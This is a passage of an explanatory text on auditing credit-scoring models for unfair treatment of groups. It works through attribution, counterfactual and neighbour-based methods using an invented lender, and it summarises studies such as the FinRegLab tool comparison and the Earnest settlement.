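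One way to use the list of candidate predictors is to retrain the tree without one of them, but this often failed. The tree remained unfair without credit history, loan purpose or savings, and without account status its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. The other way is to keep the trained tree and enter the same value of a predictor for every applicant. Treating all applicants as if they had no telephone was enough to pass the fairness tests, and the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. Giving every applicant the same loan purpose even reduced the cost of the model's mistakes by about 9%, assuming that a bad loan costs twice as much as turning away a good customer. On average, however, the changes that made the tree fair raised this cost.

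Passing the test is weak evidence of fairness when a sample has only 310 women. The procedure also tries many values and keeps those that pass, so some may pass by luck. On the German data, the researchers trained and tested the models on the same people. They used separate test data for a second experiment, on credit card customers in Taiwan, where two models failed the test for equal approval rates. Giving everyone the same value for the previous payment made one of them pass and lowered its AUC only from 0.770 to 0.767.

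Another weakness is that a predictor can qualify as a candidate for a trivial reason. If the invented lender entered 30 years at the address for everyone, it would approve almost all applicants and the gap would vanish, but the score would be useless. Similarly, in the German data, the tree approved everyone when account status was set to one particular value, and the researchers counted this as passing. They avoid choosing such fixes by comparing the accuracy of the versions that pass.

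### Guessing the group from the attributions

The thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses attributions to test for unequal treatment that equal approval rates can hide. An auditor calculates each person's Shapley values and trains a second model, the "Equal Treatment Inspector", to predict the person's group from those values alone. If it predicts better than chance, the original model must rely on the predictors differently for the two groups.

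If group B's mean income were 50,000 instead of 33,000, income would contribute 4 × (35 − 50) = −60 points to the gap. This would cancel the 60 points from years at the address, and the mean scores would be equal. But the inspector could still guess that people who gain points for years at their address and lose points for their income are more likely to belong to group A.

This standard is very demanding. A score is the average plus the person's attributions, so if the attributions have the same distribution in both groups, the scores must too. A model that passes therefore also satisfies independence, and the usual objection to independence applies. If members of one group did pay late more often, any model that used late payments would fail. A model may also pass only because the inspector is too weak to find a pattern or has too little data.

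The thesis proposes a separate test for rankings, which checks whether group membership is still related to people's positions after accounting for their relevant characteristics. Someone has to decide which characteristics are relevant. If the lender counts years at the address as relevant, the test will no longer flag most of its gap.

### Seven companies' tools on real credit data

Lenders can buy software that identifies the predictors behind a gap. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study by FinRegLab and Stanford University, Blattner, Stark and colleagues compared such tools. They used credit reports on just over 600,000 Americans who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. The models predicted serious payment problems on any credit card within 24 months. The reports did not include race, so the researchers estimated it from applicants' names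 and where they lived. They compared a minority group of Black and Hispanic applicants with a majority group of white applicants.

The researchers built four models and set each cut-off so that the model expected 5% of approved applicants to default.

| Model | Predictors | AUC | Minority approval rate divided by majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
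| XGBoost (a series of decision trees) | 652 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The large models were both more accurate and less unequal, unlike the neural network in Alcarva's study. Blattner and colleagues caution that none of the models had been through the fairness checks a lender would do, so the gaps are probably larger than in models in use.

Seven companies took part: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Six listed the ten predictors that their tools rated most responsible for the gap in each model, and some submitted two lists. The researchers added three lists from free tools. Two of the methods compared average Shapley values between the groups, as the decomposition above does.

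To test a list of predictors, the researchers changed the mix of applicants until a predictor on the list had the same distribution in both groups, then measured the approval ratio again. They compared the improvement with that from doing the same for randomly chosen predictors.

| What the tool considers | Number of lists | How often it beat random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-based importance and the link with group | 6 | 98% |
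| Another importance measure and the link with group | 2 | 88% |
| No importance measure | 3 | 19% |

The three tools in the last row did badly because of how they work. One looked only for predictors that reveal an applicant's group, so it could flag some that the model hardly uses. The other two removed or replaced unusual values of one predictor at a time, which can miss the effects of combinations of predictors.

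Even when a tool succeeds, a predictor it names may not drive the gap by itself. Equalising one named predictor in the XGBoost model raised the approval ratio by 0.12 on average across all the lists, compared with 0.04 for a random predictor. But changing the mix of applicants to equalise a predictor also changes everything related to it. For instance, if the two groups have equally many bankruptcies, they will probably also have more similar records of missed payments.

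In a second test, the researchers altered all ten named predictors in the minority group's favour and left the rest unchanged. For the logistic regression, the gap in mean predictions shrank from 0.57 to 0.05 standard deviations. For XGBoost, it shrank only to 0.51, and the approval ratio, measured at a cut-off of 10% predicted risk, fell from 0.63 to 0.51. In a model with hundreds of related predictors, a named predictor often represents a cluster of them, and changing it alone may do little to reduce the disparity or may even increase it.

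### How far did the tools agree?

The tools that did best in the first test shared an average of 7.7 out of ten predictors for the two small models and 5.7 for the two large ones. The worst tools shared fewer than one. Some of the disagreement was trivial. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) gives the example of payments that are 30, 60 or 90 days late, which a model can treat as separate predictors. Grouping similar predictors raised the best tools' agreement on the large models from 5.7 to 6.8.

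Agreement also depended on the model. The same tool, applied to two models of similar size, produced lists with only about 3.5 predictors in common. An auditor cannot assume that the same predictors produce the gap in two different models, even if both were trained on the same data.

The study could not check whether the lists were correct, because nobody knows the real causes of a gap in a model with 652 predictors. It shows that some lists are better than a random choice, but not that the best list is complete or correct.

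### Does removing the named predictors help?

The researchers also asked the companies to recommend fairer models. Two of the responses were to retrain the model without the predictors most responsible for the gap. For XGBoost, the better attempt narrowed the gap but made the model much less accurate, while the other reduced accuracy without making the model fairer. Another suggestion, giving some training records more weight than others, had almost no effect.

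Dropping predictors seemed to work better for the logistic regression, but the researchers had replaced them with others from the full set of 652, so the new model did not simply have less information. According to Hurlin and colleagues, retraining can fail because the new model tends to use other predictors related to the dropped one.

Three automated methods worked much better. The first trained models to predict accurately and keep the gap small. The researchers varied how much the gap counted to get models with different trade-offs between the two goals. The second combined this approach with adversarial debiasing, which Alcarva also used. The third tried many combinations of predictors and training settings without using applicants' groups, leaving someone else to compare the fairness of the resulting models.

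The original XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of majority applicants at a cut-off of 20% predicted risk. The fairest alternatives from the three searches raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points. Majority approvals rose by 2, 0 and 8 points, so none of the alternatives narrowed the gap by approving fewer majority applicants. However, they approved more bad loans, and the false approval rate in the minority group rose by 7, 8 and 16 points. Defaults on these loans lose the lender money and also harm the borrowers.

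The automated searches could raise the approval ratio by about 0.10 while lowering AUC by about 0.025. The improvements largely held up on a second sample with more minority applicants. Developers could also search the new sample for fairer models without knowing the applicants' groups, but the same improvement then lowered AUC by another one or two points.

The most effective methods therefore did not start with an explanation of the gap. Explanations could still be useful, because the study tested what happens when someone follows a list mechanically. The data provider had also hidden the names of some predictors, which made it harder for the companies to apply their knowledge of lending. A developer who understands why a predictor widens the gap may find a better replacement, such as the ratio of debt to income, which Blattner and colleagues say lenders often use instead of income alone.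 According to FinRegLab, lists of influential predictors can also help lenders spot a predictor so closely tied to a protected attribute that using it might count as intentional discrimination.

### Can a lender defend a predictor that widens the gap?

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Blattner and colleagues describe three steps in a disparate impact case:

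1. The person or agency bringing the case shows that a practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting defaults.
3. The other side can still win by showing that an alternative would reasonably meet the same need with a less discriminatory effect.

The invented lender would probably lose the first step, since it approves members of B only half as often as members of A. The decomposition would point to years at the address. But that predictor's contribution of 60 points does not settle the second step, because it is calculated only from the formula and the groups' average stays, not from who repaid.

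Suppose that, among people with the same income and payment record, each additional year at an address improves the chance of repayment by the same amount in both groups. The lender could then argue that the predictor measures risk. If longer stays predicted repayment only in group A, members of B would lose points for something that doesn't predict whether they repay. The predictor would contribute 60 points to the gap in either case.

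When groups have different default rates, accurate predictors of default will usually differ between the groups too. Blattner and colleagues point out that lenders then have to weigh the risk of discrimination against the risk of lending to people who cannot repay. They add that if lenders charged minority borrowers unfairly high interest in the past, the extra cost may have caused some of the defaults that a model now uses as evidence of risk.

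Even a relevant predictor can fail at the third step. If rent payment records predicted defaults as well as years at the address but produced a smaller gap, the lender would find it hard to justify keeping years at the address. In 2023, FinRegLab reported that American regulators had not said when lenders must search for alternatives or how much accuracy they must give up. It was also unclear what should happen if a model helped one protected group but harmed another. Some people in the industry suggested that an alternative model should count as good enough if its accuracy fell within the range lenders already accept for business purposes.

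Some search methods use applicants' race during training to reduce the gap, and some lenders feared that this could itself count as disparate treatment. According to FinRegLab, lenders that used machine learning were increasingly letting their compliance teams run the searches, while keeping data on protected attributes away from the developers of the original model.

### A college's default rate

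One predictor was central to a case against Earnest, a company that refinances student loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest's model used the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their federal loans, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms. Her office also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement in July 2025.

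If Black and Hispanic students are more likely to attend colleges with high default rates, using a college's default rate as a predictor widens the gap between groups, even though the predictor does not include race. Two applicants with the same income and a perfect payment record could also receive different scores because of how often other students from their colleges defaulted. A lender could argue that the rate is still relevant to risk, for example because it reflects how well graduates do in the job market.

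A lender can test the defence by fitting the model with and without the college's default rate. If the rate adds little accuracy to a model that already includes an applicant's own income and payment history, the model without it is a strong candidate for a less discriminatory alternative. If it adds a lot, the lender has a better case for business need, but may still have to look for a predictor that captures the same risk more directly. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether its use of the rate was justified.

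## What do the influential predictors in one decision reveal?

The gap between two groups' average scores does little to explain why a lender refused a particular applicant. A local attribution divides the difference between that applicant's score and a reference score among the predictors.

The refused applicant from group B earns 36,000, has lived at the same address for three years and has never paid late. Starting from the mean score of 506, income adds 8 points, years at the address subtract 45 and late payments add 20, which gives 489. Because the loan formula has fixed weights, these figures are also the applicant's marginal Shapley values. They change if the lender starts from the mean of one group instead:

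| Predictor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with group A | Compared with group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 506 | 540 | 472 |
| Income | +8 | +4 | +12 |
| Years at address | −45 | −75 | −15 |
| Late payments | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Applicant's score | 489 | 489 | 489 |

All three columns are correct, but the short stay lowers the score by 75 points in one and only 15 in another. If the lender compared applicants from group B only with each other, length of stay would look unimportant, although it produces most of the gap between the groups.

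### LIME

For a model without fixed weights, an auditor can approximate the scores near one case with a simple formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method for this called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the case and alter some of the entries in each.
2. Run the copies through the model and record the scores.
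3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a formula with only a few predictors to the scores, so that errors on the closest copies count most.

In symbols, LIME selects the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the model, x is the original case and z is a copy. D is the distance between them, and σ determines how quickly the weight π falls with distance. The last term, Ω, penalises formulas with too many predictors.

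Suppose the lender changes its formula so that only the first four years at an address earn points. To keep the calculation short, the auditor makes five copies of the refused applicant's record, changes only the years at the address, and sets σ to 1.

| Years at address | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 459 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 474 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 489 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 504 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 504 | 0.02 |

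The straight line that best fits these scores rises by 14.4 points per year. For someone who has lived at their address for eight years, all the nearby copies have the same score, so the slope is zero. The slope also depends on σ. If the auditor sets σ to 3, the more distant copies get more weight and the refused applicant's slope drops to 12.2.

Because local explanations can differ between applicants, they can reveal rules that are hard to see in averages. For the model that penalises late payments only in some neighbourhoods, LIME would show an 80-point deduction for a late-paying applicant in one of those neighbourhoods and no deduction for one who lives elsewhere.

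Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME on a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer could spot a suspicious proxy in a scoring model the same way.

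LIME works poorly if a model's scores vary irregularly even close to the case, because no simple formula fits them well. An auditor can check the fit by comparing the formula's results with the model's scores for the copies.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

The attribution for the refused applicant includes 20 points for having no late payments, but it doesn't directly show what would have led to approval. In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) prefer counterfactual explanations for studying unfair decisions because they explain the decision itself, while attributions explain a score. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have produced a different result. With four years at the address instead of three, the applicant would have scored 504 and received the loan. An income of 38,750 would also have been enough.

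Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommend looking for the smallest such change. Their search solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's record, x′ is the altered record and y′ is the target score. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the original record. The computer repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target.

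Which change is smallest depends on the distance d, because years and money have different units. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each predictor by its median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the median, and adding up the results. If the lender's data are roughly bell-shaped, this deviation is 2.7 years for length of stay and 6,700 for income. The extra year then has a distance of 0.37, slightly smaller than the 0.41 for the extra income. If the changes were squared before being added, the smallest change would be a mixture of about six more months at the address and 850 more in income. Wachter and colleagues prefer unsquared distances partly because they tend to produce explanations that change fewer predictors.

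A counterfactual explanation can help someone find an error in their record. If the applicant has actually lived at the address for four years, the lender's mistake determined the decision. The explanation is less reliable as advice, because changing one thing in real life may change another. Suppose the applicant moves to another city for a job that pays 10,000 more. The higher income adds 40 points, but the move resets the years at the address to zero and subtracts 45, so the score falls to 484. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe methods that account for such side effects, but these require a model of how the predictors affect one another.

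### What happens if only the protected attribute changes?

The flip test changes a person's protected attribute, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the decision changes. If the lender switches the refused applicant from group B to group A, the score remains 489, because group is not an input. The test shows that the formula does not use group directly, but it does not measure the effect of years at the address, which the switch leaves at three.

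The test can miss even direct use of group membership if an auditor looks only at decisions. Suppose the formula deducted 5 points from every member of B. The applicant would score 484 as a member of B and 489 as a member of A, and the lender would refuse the loan in both cases. An auditor should therefore compare the scores as well.

When a model uses a protected attribute, an explanation of a single decision can reveal this. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score in the law school admission test (LSAT). They searched for the smallest change that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. The change was a different LSAT score for the three white students, but a higher LSAT score and a change of race to white for the two Black students.

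Race did not appear in the explanations for the white students, even though the model used it. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a protected attribute may have been relevant even if a counterfactual explanation leaves it unchanged. They also think that statistics on many people are generally better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias.

Goethals and colleagues combined the two approaches by counting how many people's predictions changed when they flipped the protected attribute. They trained random forests on several public data sets. In data on law graduates, 45 people would have been predicted to pass the bar exam if they had been white, while only three would have been if they had not been white. In data on young offenders in Catalonia, the model predicted that 28 foreigners would reoffend, but it would have predicted the opposite for seven of them if they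 had been locals. No local would have benefited from being a foreigner.

### Counterfactual fairness

Membership of a group can affect a person's life long before they apply for a loan. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore proposed a more demanding test, in which changing the protected attribute also changes whatever depends on it. A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same decision in a world where they belonged to another group:

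P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the model's prediction, A is the protected attribute and X is the rest of the person's record. U stands for background factors that the attribute does not affect, and the arrow means setting the attribute to a particular value. Despite the similar name, a counterfactual explanation instead starts from a different decision and searches for inputs that would produce it.

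The calculation for the refused applicant has three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to this person. Members of B earn 33,000 and have lived at their address for four years on average, so the applicant earns 3,000 more than is typical and has stayed one year less.
2. Change the group from B to A.
3. Recalculate the record. Members of A average 35,000 and eight years, so the applicant would have an income of 38,000 and seven years at the address, which gives a score of 557.

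The lender would have approved this version of the applicant, so the refusal is not counterfactually fair. *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, a philosophical discussion of counterfactual fairness, notes that the idea seems likely to work for "blind" models, which receive no information about group membership. The loan formula is one of these models.

But the third step assumes that belonging to B causes both lower incomes and shorter stays. Someone could argue that the groups differ for other reasons. The result then depends on which causal model we accept:

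| What group membership affects | Applicant's record as a member of A | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither predictor | 36,000 and 3 years | 489 | Refused |
| Income only | 38,000 and 3 years | 497 | Refused |
| Years at address only | 36,000 and 7 years | 549 | Approved |
| Both | 38,000 and 7 years | 557 | Approved |

The averages in the lender's records are the same in all four cases, so they cannot settle the argument. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying a causal model is a strong assumption. Goethals and colleagues object that some of the assumptions cannot be tested. They add that discrimination law in several countries does not require proof that the protected attribute caused the harm, so the test could miss cases that a court would recognise.

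Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) raise a deeper objection in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. They consider the claim that Nora, an imaginary woman whose mortgage application fails, would have received the loan if she had not been Latina. To judge this claim, we need to know what race is and whether to compare her with a Nora who has the same job and address or one whose life was different from birth. They argue that people who choose different standards of similarity can reach contradictory conclusions. The table above shows a small version of this problem, since each row describes a different imaginary applicant.

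The causal approach explains why removing a protected attribute can make a model less fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer uses only car colour, it overcharges people of that race. If it also uses race in a linear model, it can separate the two reasons for buying a red car and charge only for aggressiveness.

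A model is certain to be counterfactually fair if it uses only information that the protected attribute does not affect. Szepannek and Lübke apply a simple version of this in the correction described earlier, which replaces each predictor with the part that the attribute cannot account for. If the lender kept its weights but measured everyone against their own group's average, the refused applicant would score 506 + 12 − 15 + 20 = 523 and get the loan.

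The correction gives different scores to people who differ only in group membership. If two people both earn 35,000, have lived at their address for six years and have an average record of late payments, the original formula gives each of them 510 points. The corrected one gives 476 to the person from A and 544 to the person from B. Whether that is fair depends on whether group membership caused the difference in how long people stay at an address. Counterfactual fairness can also conflict with accuracy. If prejudiced employers make members of one group more likely to lose their jobs and default, even a lender that predicted every default correctly would fail the test.

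Other methods avoid causal models by matching people. FlipTest, which Goethals and colleagues describe, pairs the members of two groups so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, then looks for pairs with different decisions. If both groups' records had the same spread, the refused applicant's partner would have an income of 38,000 and seven years at the address, the same as the imaginary applicant in the last row of the table. But the pairing shows only that the two people hold similar positions within their groups, not what would have happened to either of them. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) also avoids a causal model, by matching applicants with similar merits.

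### Which predictors appear in each group's explanations?

Proxies can become visible when an auditor compares many counterfactual explanations. Goethals and colleagues call their method for this PreCoF, for "predictive counterfactual fairness". They first train a model without the protected attribute. For each person with an unfavourable prediction, they then change one predictor at a time and note which changes reverse the prediction. They try typical values, such as the deciles of a numerical predictor. The measure for predictor j is

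PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, other group)

where CoF is the share of people with an unfavourable prediction for whom changing j alone is enough.

Their toy example has five girls and five boys. The model predicts failure for pupils who attend School 2 or have a low IQ, which covers four girls and three boys. Changing the school reverses the prediction for all four girls but only one of the three boys, so PreCoF for school is 100% − 33%, or 67 percentage points. Hobbies are more closely related to sex than school is, but changing them has no effect because the model does not use them. PreCoF therefore avoids the mistake of one of the tools in the study by Blattner and colleagues, which looked only for predictors that reveal a person's group.

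Goethals and colleagues used real data to compare the gap in favourable predictions across three versions of each model: one that included the protected attribute, one that left it out, and one that also left out the predictor with the highest PreCoF.

| Groups | Predictor with the highest PreCoF | Gap with the attribute (points) | Gap without it | Gap without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men (income) | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
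| Foreigners and locals (reoffending) | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Girls and boys (school grades) | School | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Non-white and white graduates (bar exam) | LSAT score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

In the Catalan data, national group was an obvious substitute for foreign status. Deleting it nearly closed the gap and lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 70.8%. Deleting marital status from the income model barely helped, probably because other predictors, such as relationship status, carried similar information. The relationship status "husband" applied only to men.

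The school data show that a flip test can be misleading. The model made favourable predictions for fewer girls than boys, even though girls had higher grades on average. More of the girls attended a school with lower average grades, which lowered their predictions. The flip test suggested a bias against boys instead, because three boys would have received a better prediction as girls and no girl would have received a better one as a boy. Removing sex from the inputs widened the gap in favourable predictions because the model could no longer take girls' better results into account.

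PreCoF identifies predictors that deserve a closer look, and Goethals and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide whether using them is justified. The method needs enough people with unfavourable predictions in each group, so Goethals and colleagues did not try it on the small German credit data set. It also does not account for the size of a change. Income and years at the address would both count for the invented lender's refused applicant. They would count just as much for someone 100 points below the cut-off, if a high enough value of either could secure approval.

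### Does one group have to change more?

In the bar exam data, almost every predictor appeared more often in the explanations for white graduates. Goethals and colleagues explain that white graduates with unfavourable predictions were closer to the cut-off, so one change was enough to make the prediction favourable more often than it was for other graduates. Approval rates do not measure this form of inequality.

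Researchers call the average distance between people's records and their counterfactuals the burden on a group:

Burden(G) = (1/|G|) × Σ distance(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

The sum covers the people in group G who received an unfavourable decision, and |G| is the number of those people. To calculate it for the invented lender, suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 72 points, which fits the approval rates of 71% and 35%. Refused applicants then fall an average of 45 points below the cut-off in group A and 69 in group B. At 15 points a year, they would need another 3.0 years at the same address in group A and 4.6 in group B.

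Fragkathoulas and colleagues also describe a version that counts only people whom the model wrongly refused. It adds up their distances and divides by the number of people in the group who deserved a favourable decision. It also divides by the number of predictors, but this does not affect a comparison between groups. The lender wrongly refused 100 of the 600 repayers in A and 330 of the 600 in B. If these people are as far from the cut-off as other refused applicants in their group, the burden per repayer is 100 × 3.0/600 = 0.5 years in A and 330 × 4.6/600 = 2.5 years in B. The burden is five times as large in B because its repayers are wrongly refused more often and are further from approval when refused. A real lender could not calculate this, since it does not know which refused applicants would have repaid.

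An auditor can also choose an action and check how many people it would help, rather than measure distance. FACTS, another method in Fragkathoulas and colleagues' survey, looks for subgroups in which the same actions work less often for one protected group than another. In the loan example, two more years at the address would get 43% of the refused applicants in A over the cut-off, but 25% of those in B.

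People can also receive advice of unequal quality. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports Artelt and Hammer's finding that counterfactual explanations for minority groups were more sensitive to small variations in the inputs. If a lender recorded a minority applicant's details slightly wrongly, the suggested change might not lead to approval. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) therefore considers two requirements together: similar people should receive similar suggestions, and reversing a decision should be about equally hard for each protected group.

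An unequal burden, like unequal approval rates, can arise even if the lender assesses everyone accurately, because the refused members of a group with a higher risk of default will often be further from the cut-off. The size of the burden also depends on how the auditor measures distance. For example, staying another year at an address may take no effort for a homeowner but be impossible for a tenant with a short lease.

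### Which facts are enough for the decision?

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision whatever their other entries are, and that would lose this guarantee if any fact were removed. For the refused applicant, an income of 36,000 and three years at the address guarantee refusal. The explanation can leave out late payments, because the applicant has none and any other value would only lower the score. It can also leave out group. It needs both income and years, because if either were unknown, a high value could lead to approval.

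Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, find these explanations by removing entries from a record one at a time. They put an entry back if any possible person who shares the remaining ones would get a different decision. They applied this method to a simplified version of the German credit data with ten yes-or-no predictors. For example, the model rated a woman named Hawa a good risk. They dropped her sex from the explanation because removing it could not change the decision, and were left with her age, account balance, loan duration and loan purpose.

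To find proxies, Sonna and Grastien add rules about which combinations of characteristics occur in reality. If all the real people who fit an explanation belong to one group, the explanation acts as a proxy for that group, even if it does not mention the group. The explanation for Yahya, a man with a good rating, included being single and borrowing to buy a car. No single woman in their data had borrowed for a car, so the explanation fitted only men. A flip test could not reliably detect this, because Sonna and Grastien prove that when such a proxy exists, two models that differ only in how they treat people who do not exist can get different results on the test.

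They nevertheless conclude that the decision about Yahya was fair. His counterpart, in their view, is a woman with the same age, savings and loan duration who is not single, and she would also have received a good rating. This conclusion assumes that the two are equally creditworthy.

The rules can also be wrong. The one about single women reflects a gap in a data set rather than a fact about the world, and it fails for Hawa, whose record describes a single woman borrowing for a car. The definition of a proxy is also strict, because it requires certainty about the person's group. If nobody in group A had lived at their address for less than four years, the refused applicant's explanation would fit only members of B, and the method would detect a proxy. A single member of A with the same income and length of stay would prevent this, although years at the address would still produce most of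 the gap between the groups. Sonna and Grastien present their work as a proof of concept and plan to test it on larger data sets.

### Explanations as evidence of fairness

In *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, Leben (2023) considers what people scored by a model should want from an explanation. He begins with Joseph, a Californian with an excellent credit score of 820 who was denied a Bank of America credit card. The bank told him it had relied partly on a different score from the company SageStream, but he could not get a satisfactory account of how SageStream had calculated it. Leben argues that explanations are valuable to people like Joseph because they provide evidence of whether a past decision was fair.

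Two kinds of counterfactual give evidence that a decision was fair. Positive evidence shows that changes within the person's control would have led to a better decision. Negative evidence shows that changing something irrelevant, such as race or gender, would not have led to a better one. Both assume that only things people could plausibly control justify treating them differently. Positive evidence is stronger when the change is easier. For example, "You would have been approved if you had paid off $2,000 of debt" is better evidence of fairness than "You would have been approved if you had paid off $5,000 of debt and changed careers."

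Leben does not consider attributions essential. In a simple points system, they also show how much a change would help the applicant, but in a complex model they generally do not. He also does not think that lenders owe applicants advice. A lender that refuses credit blocks an opportunity and must justify doing so, but if the refusal was fair, helping the applicant succeed next time is an optional kindness. Three late payments last year can therefore be good evidence that a refusal was fair, even though the applicant cannot undo them.

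For the invented lender, the positive evidence is weak. Late payments are the predictor most clearly under the applicant's control, and the applicant already had a perfect record. Approval would have required 2,750 more income or another year at the address. Someone who moved could perhaps have stayed, unless their landlord ended the lease. A college's default rate, the predictor in the Earnest case, is worse by this standard, because applicants cannot control whether other students repay their loans.

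Changing the applicant's group does not affect the score, which at first favours the lender. But Leben's answer to critics such as Kasirzadeh and Smart makes the test harder to pass. He agrees that race is not a simple feature that can change by itself, and suggests changing the features that most closely predict it. In the loan example, that feature is years at the address. With seven years, the figure from the causal calculation, the applicant would score 549 and get the loan.

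The fact that a longer stay would have led to approval therefore supports the lender if applicants can choose how long they stay, but counts against it if length of stay is a proxy for group. Leben's two tests do not settle which description is right. They also concern individuals, and he acknowledges that they can conflict with treating groups equally. In the United States, the median wealth of white families in 2019 was about $188,000, compared with $24,000 for Black families. A lender that used wealth in its decisions could give every refused applicant a good explanation and still approve far fewer Black applicants.

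## What do neighbouring cases reveal?

A lender can also explain a refusal by showing how it treated similar applicants, which researchers call case-based or example-based explanation. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) defines it as weighting the training cases by how much they influence the model or a single prediction. The simplest version picks the few past cases most like the applicant's.

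The refused applicant has an income of 36,000, three years at their address and no late payments. Suppose the lender looks up the five past applicants from each group who are closest to this applicant in income and late payments. None of the ten has ever paid late.

| Group | Income (thousands) | Years at address | Score | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 7 | 549 | Approved | Repaid |
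| A | 35 | 12 | 620 | Approved | Repaid |
| A | 37 | 9 | 583 | Approved | Defaulted |
| A | 36 | 5 | 519 | Approved | Repaid |
| A | 35 | 2 | 470 | Refused | Unknown |
| B | 35 | 3 | 485 | Refused | Unknown |
| B | 37 | 2 | 478 | Refused | Unknown |
| B | 36 | 1 | 459 | Refused | Unknown |
| B | 36 | 6 | 534 | Approved | Repaid |
| B | 35 | 8 | 560 | Approved | Repaid |

Even without the formula, the applicant could work out from this list that length of stay matters. In both groups, the lender approved everyone with at least five years at their address and refused everyone with three or fewer. The last column shows that five of the six approved neighbours repaid, which an attribution would not show. This does not show that the lender is too strict, because all six had lived at their address longer than the applicant, and nobody knows whether the refused neighbours would have repaid.

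### Treating similar people similarly

Neighbours matter because of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. Szepannek and Lübke's formula applies it to scores. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, apply it to the chances of each decision:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) gives the probability that x receives each possible decision. D measures how much these probabilities differ between the two people, and d measures how different the people are for the purpose of the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

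For a yes-or-no decision, D is the gap between the two people's chances of approval. The loan formula violates the condition at its cut-off. Applicants who score 499 and 501 may be almost identical, but the first is certain to be refused and the second is certain to be approved, so D is 1. To meet the condition, the lender would need a lottery, such as one where the chance of approval rises steadily from 0% at 450 points to 100% at 550. The two applicants' chances would then be 49% and 51%. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow random decisions, and they show how to compute the rule that meets the condition and costs the lender least.

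Meeting the condition does not guarantee that groups get similar results. Dwork and colleagues prove that the groups' approval rates can differ by no more than the average distance between their members when we pair them as closely as possible. A distance of 0.05 limits the gap to 5 percentage points, but the condition permits a large gap if the groups are far apart.

Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up 10% of the population. Nine tenths of its members have low credit scores, and so does an equal number of people in the majority. A hostile lender could show an offensive advertisement to everyone with a low score. This would treat similar people alike but drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority.

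The condition is also hard to verify because it covers every pair of people who might apply. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that nobody can guarantee it from a sample, since a pair outside the sample could violate it.

### Situation testing

Situation testing checks the principle for one person at a time. It began as a legal method, in which investigators compare the treatment of pairs of similar people who differ only in a protected attribute. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, adapted it to records of past decisions. "k-NN" stands for "k nearest neighbours". The algorithm has five steps:

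1. Choose a distance that measures how different two people's records are, without using the protected attribute.
2. Find the k people in the protected group whose records are closest to the person's own.
3. Find the k closest people outside the protected group.
4. Calculate the share refused in each set and subtract the share outside the group from the share inside it.
5. Flag the case if the difference is above a chosen threshold.

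In the table, k is 5. The lender refused three of the five neighbours from B and one of the five from A, a difference of 60% − 20% = 40 percentage points.

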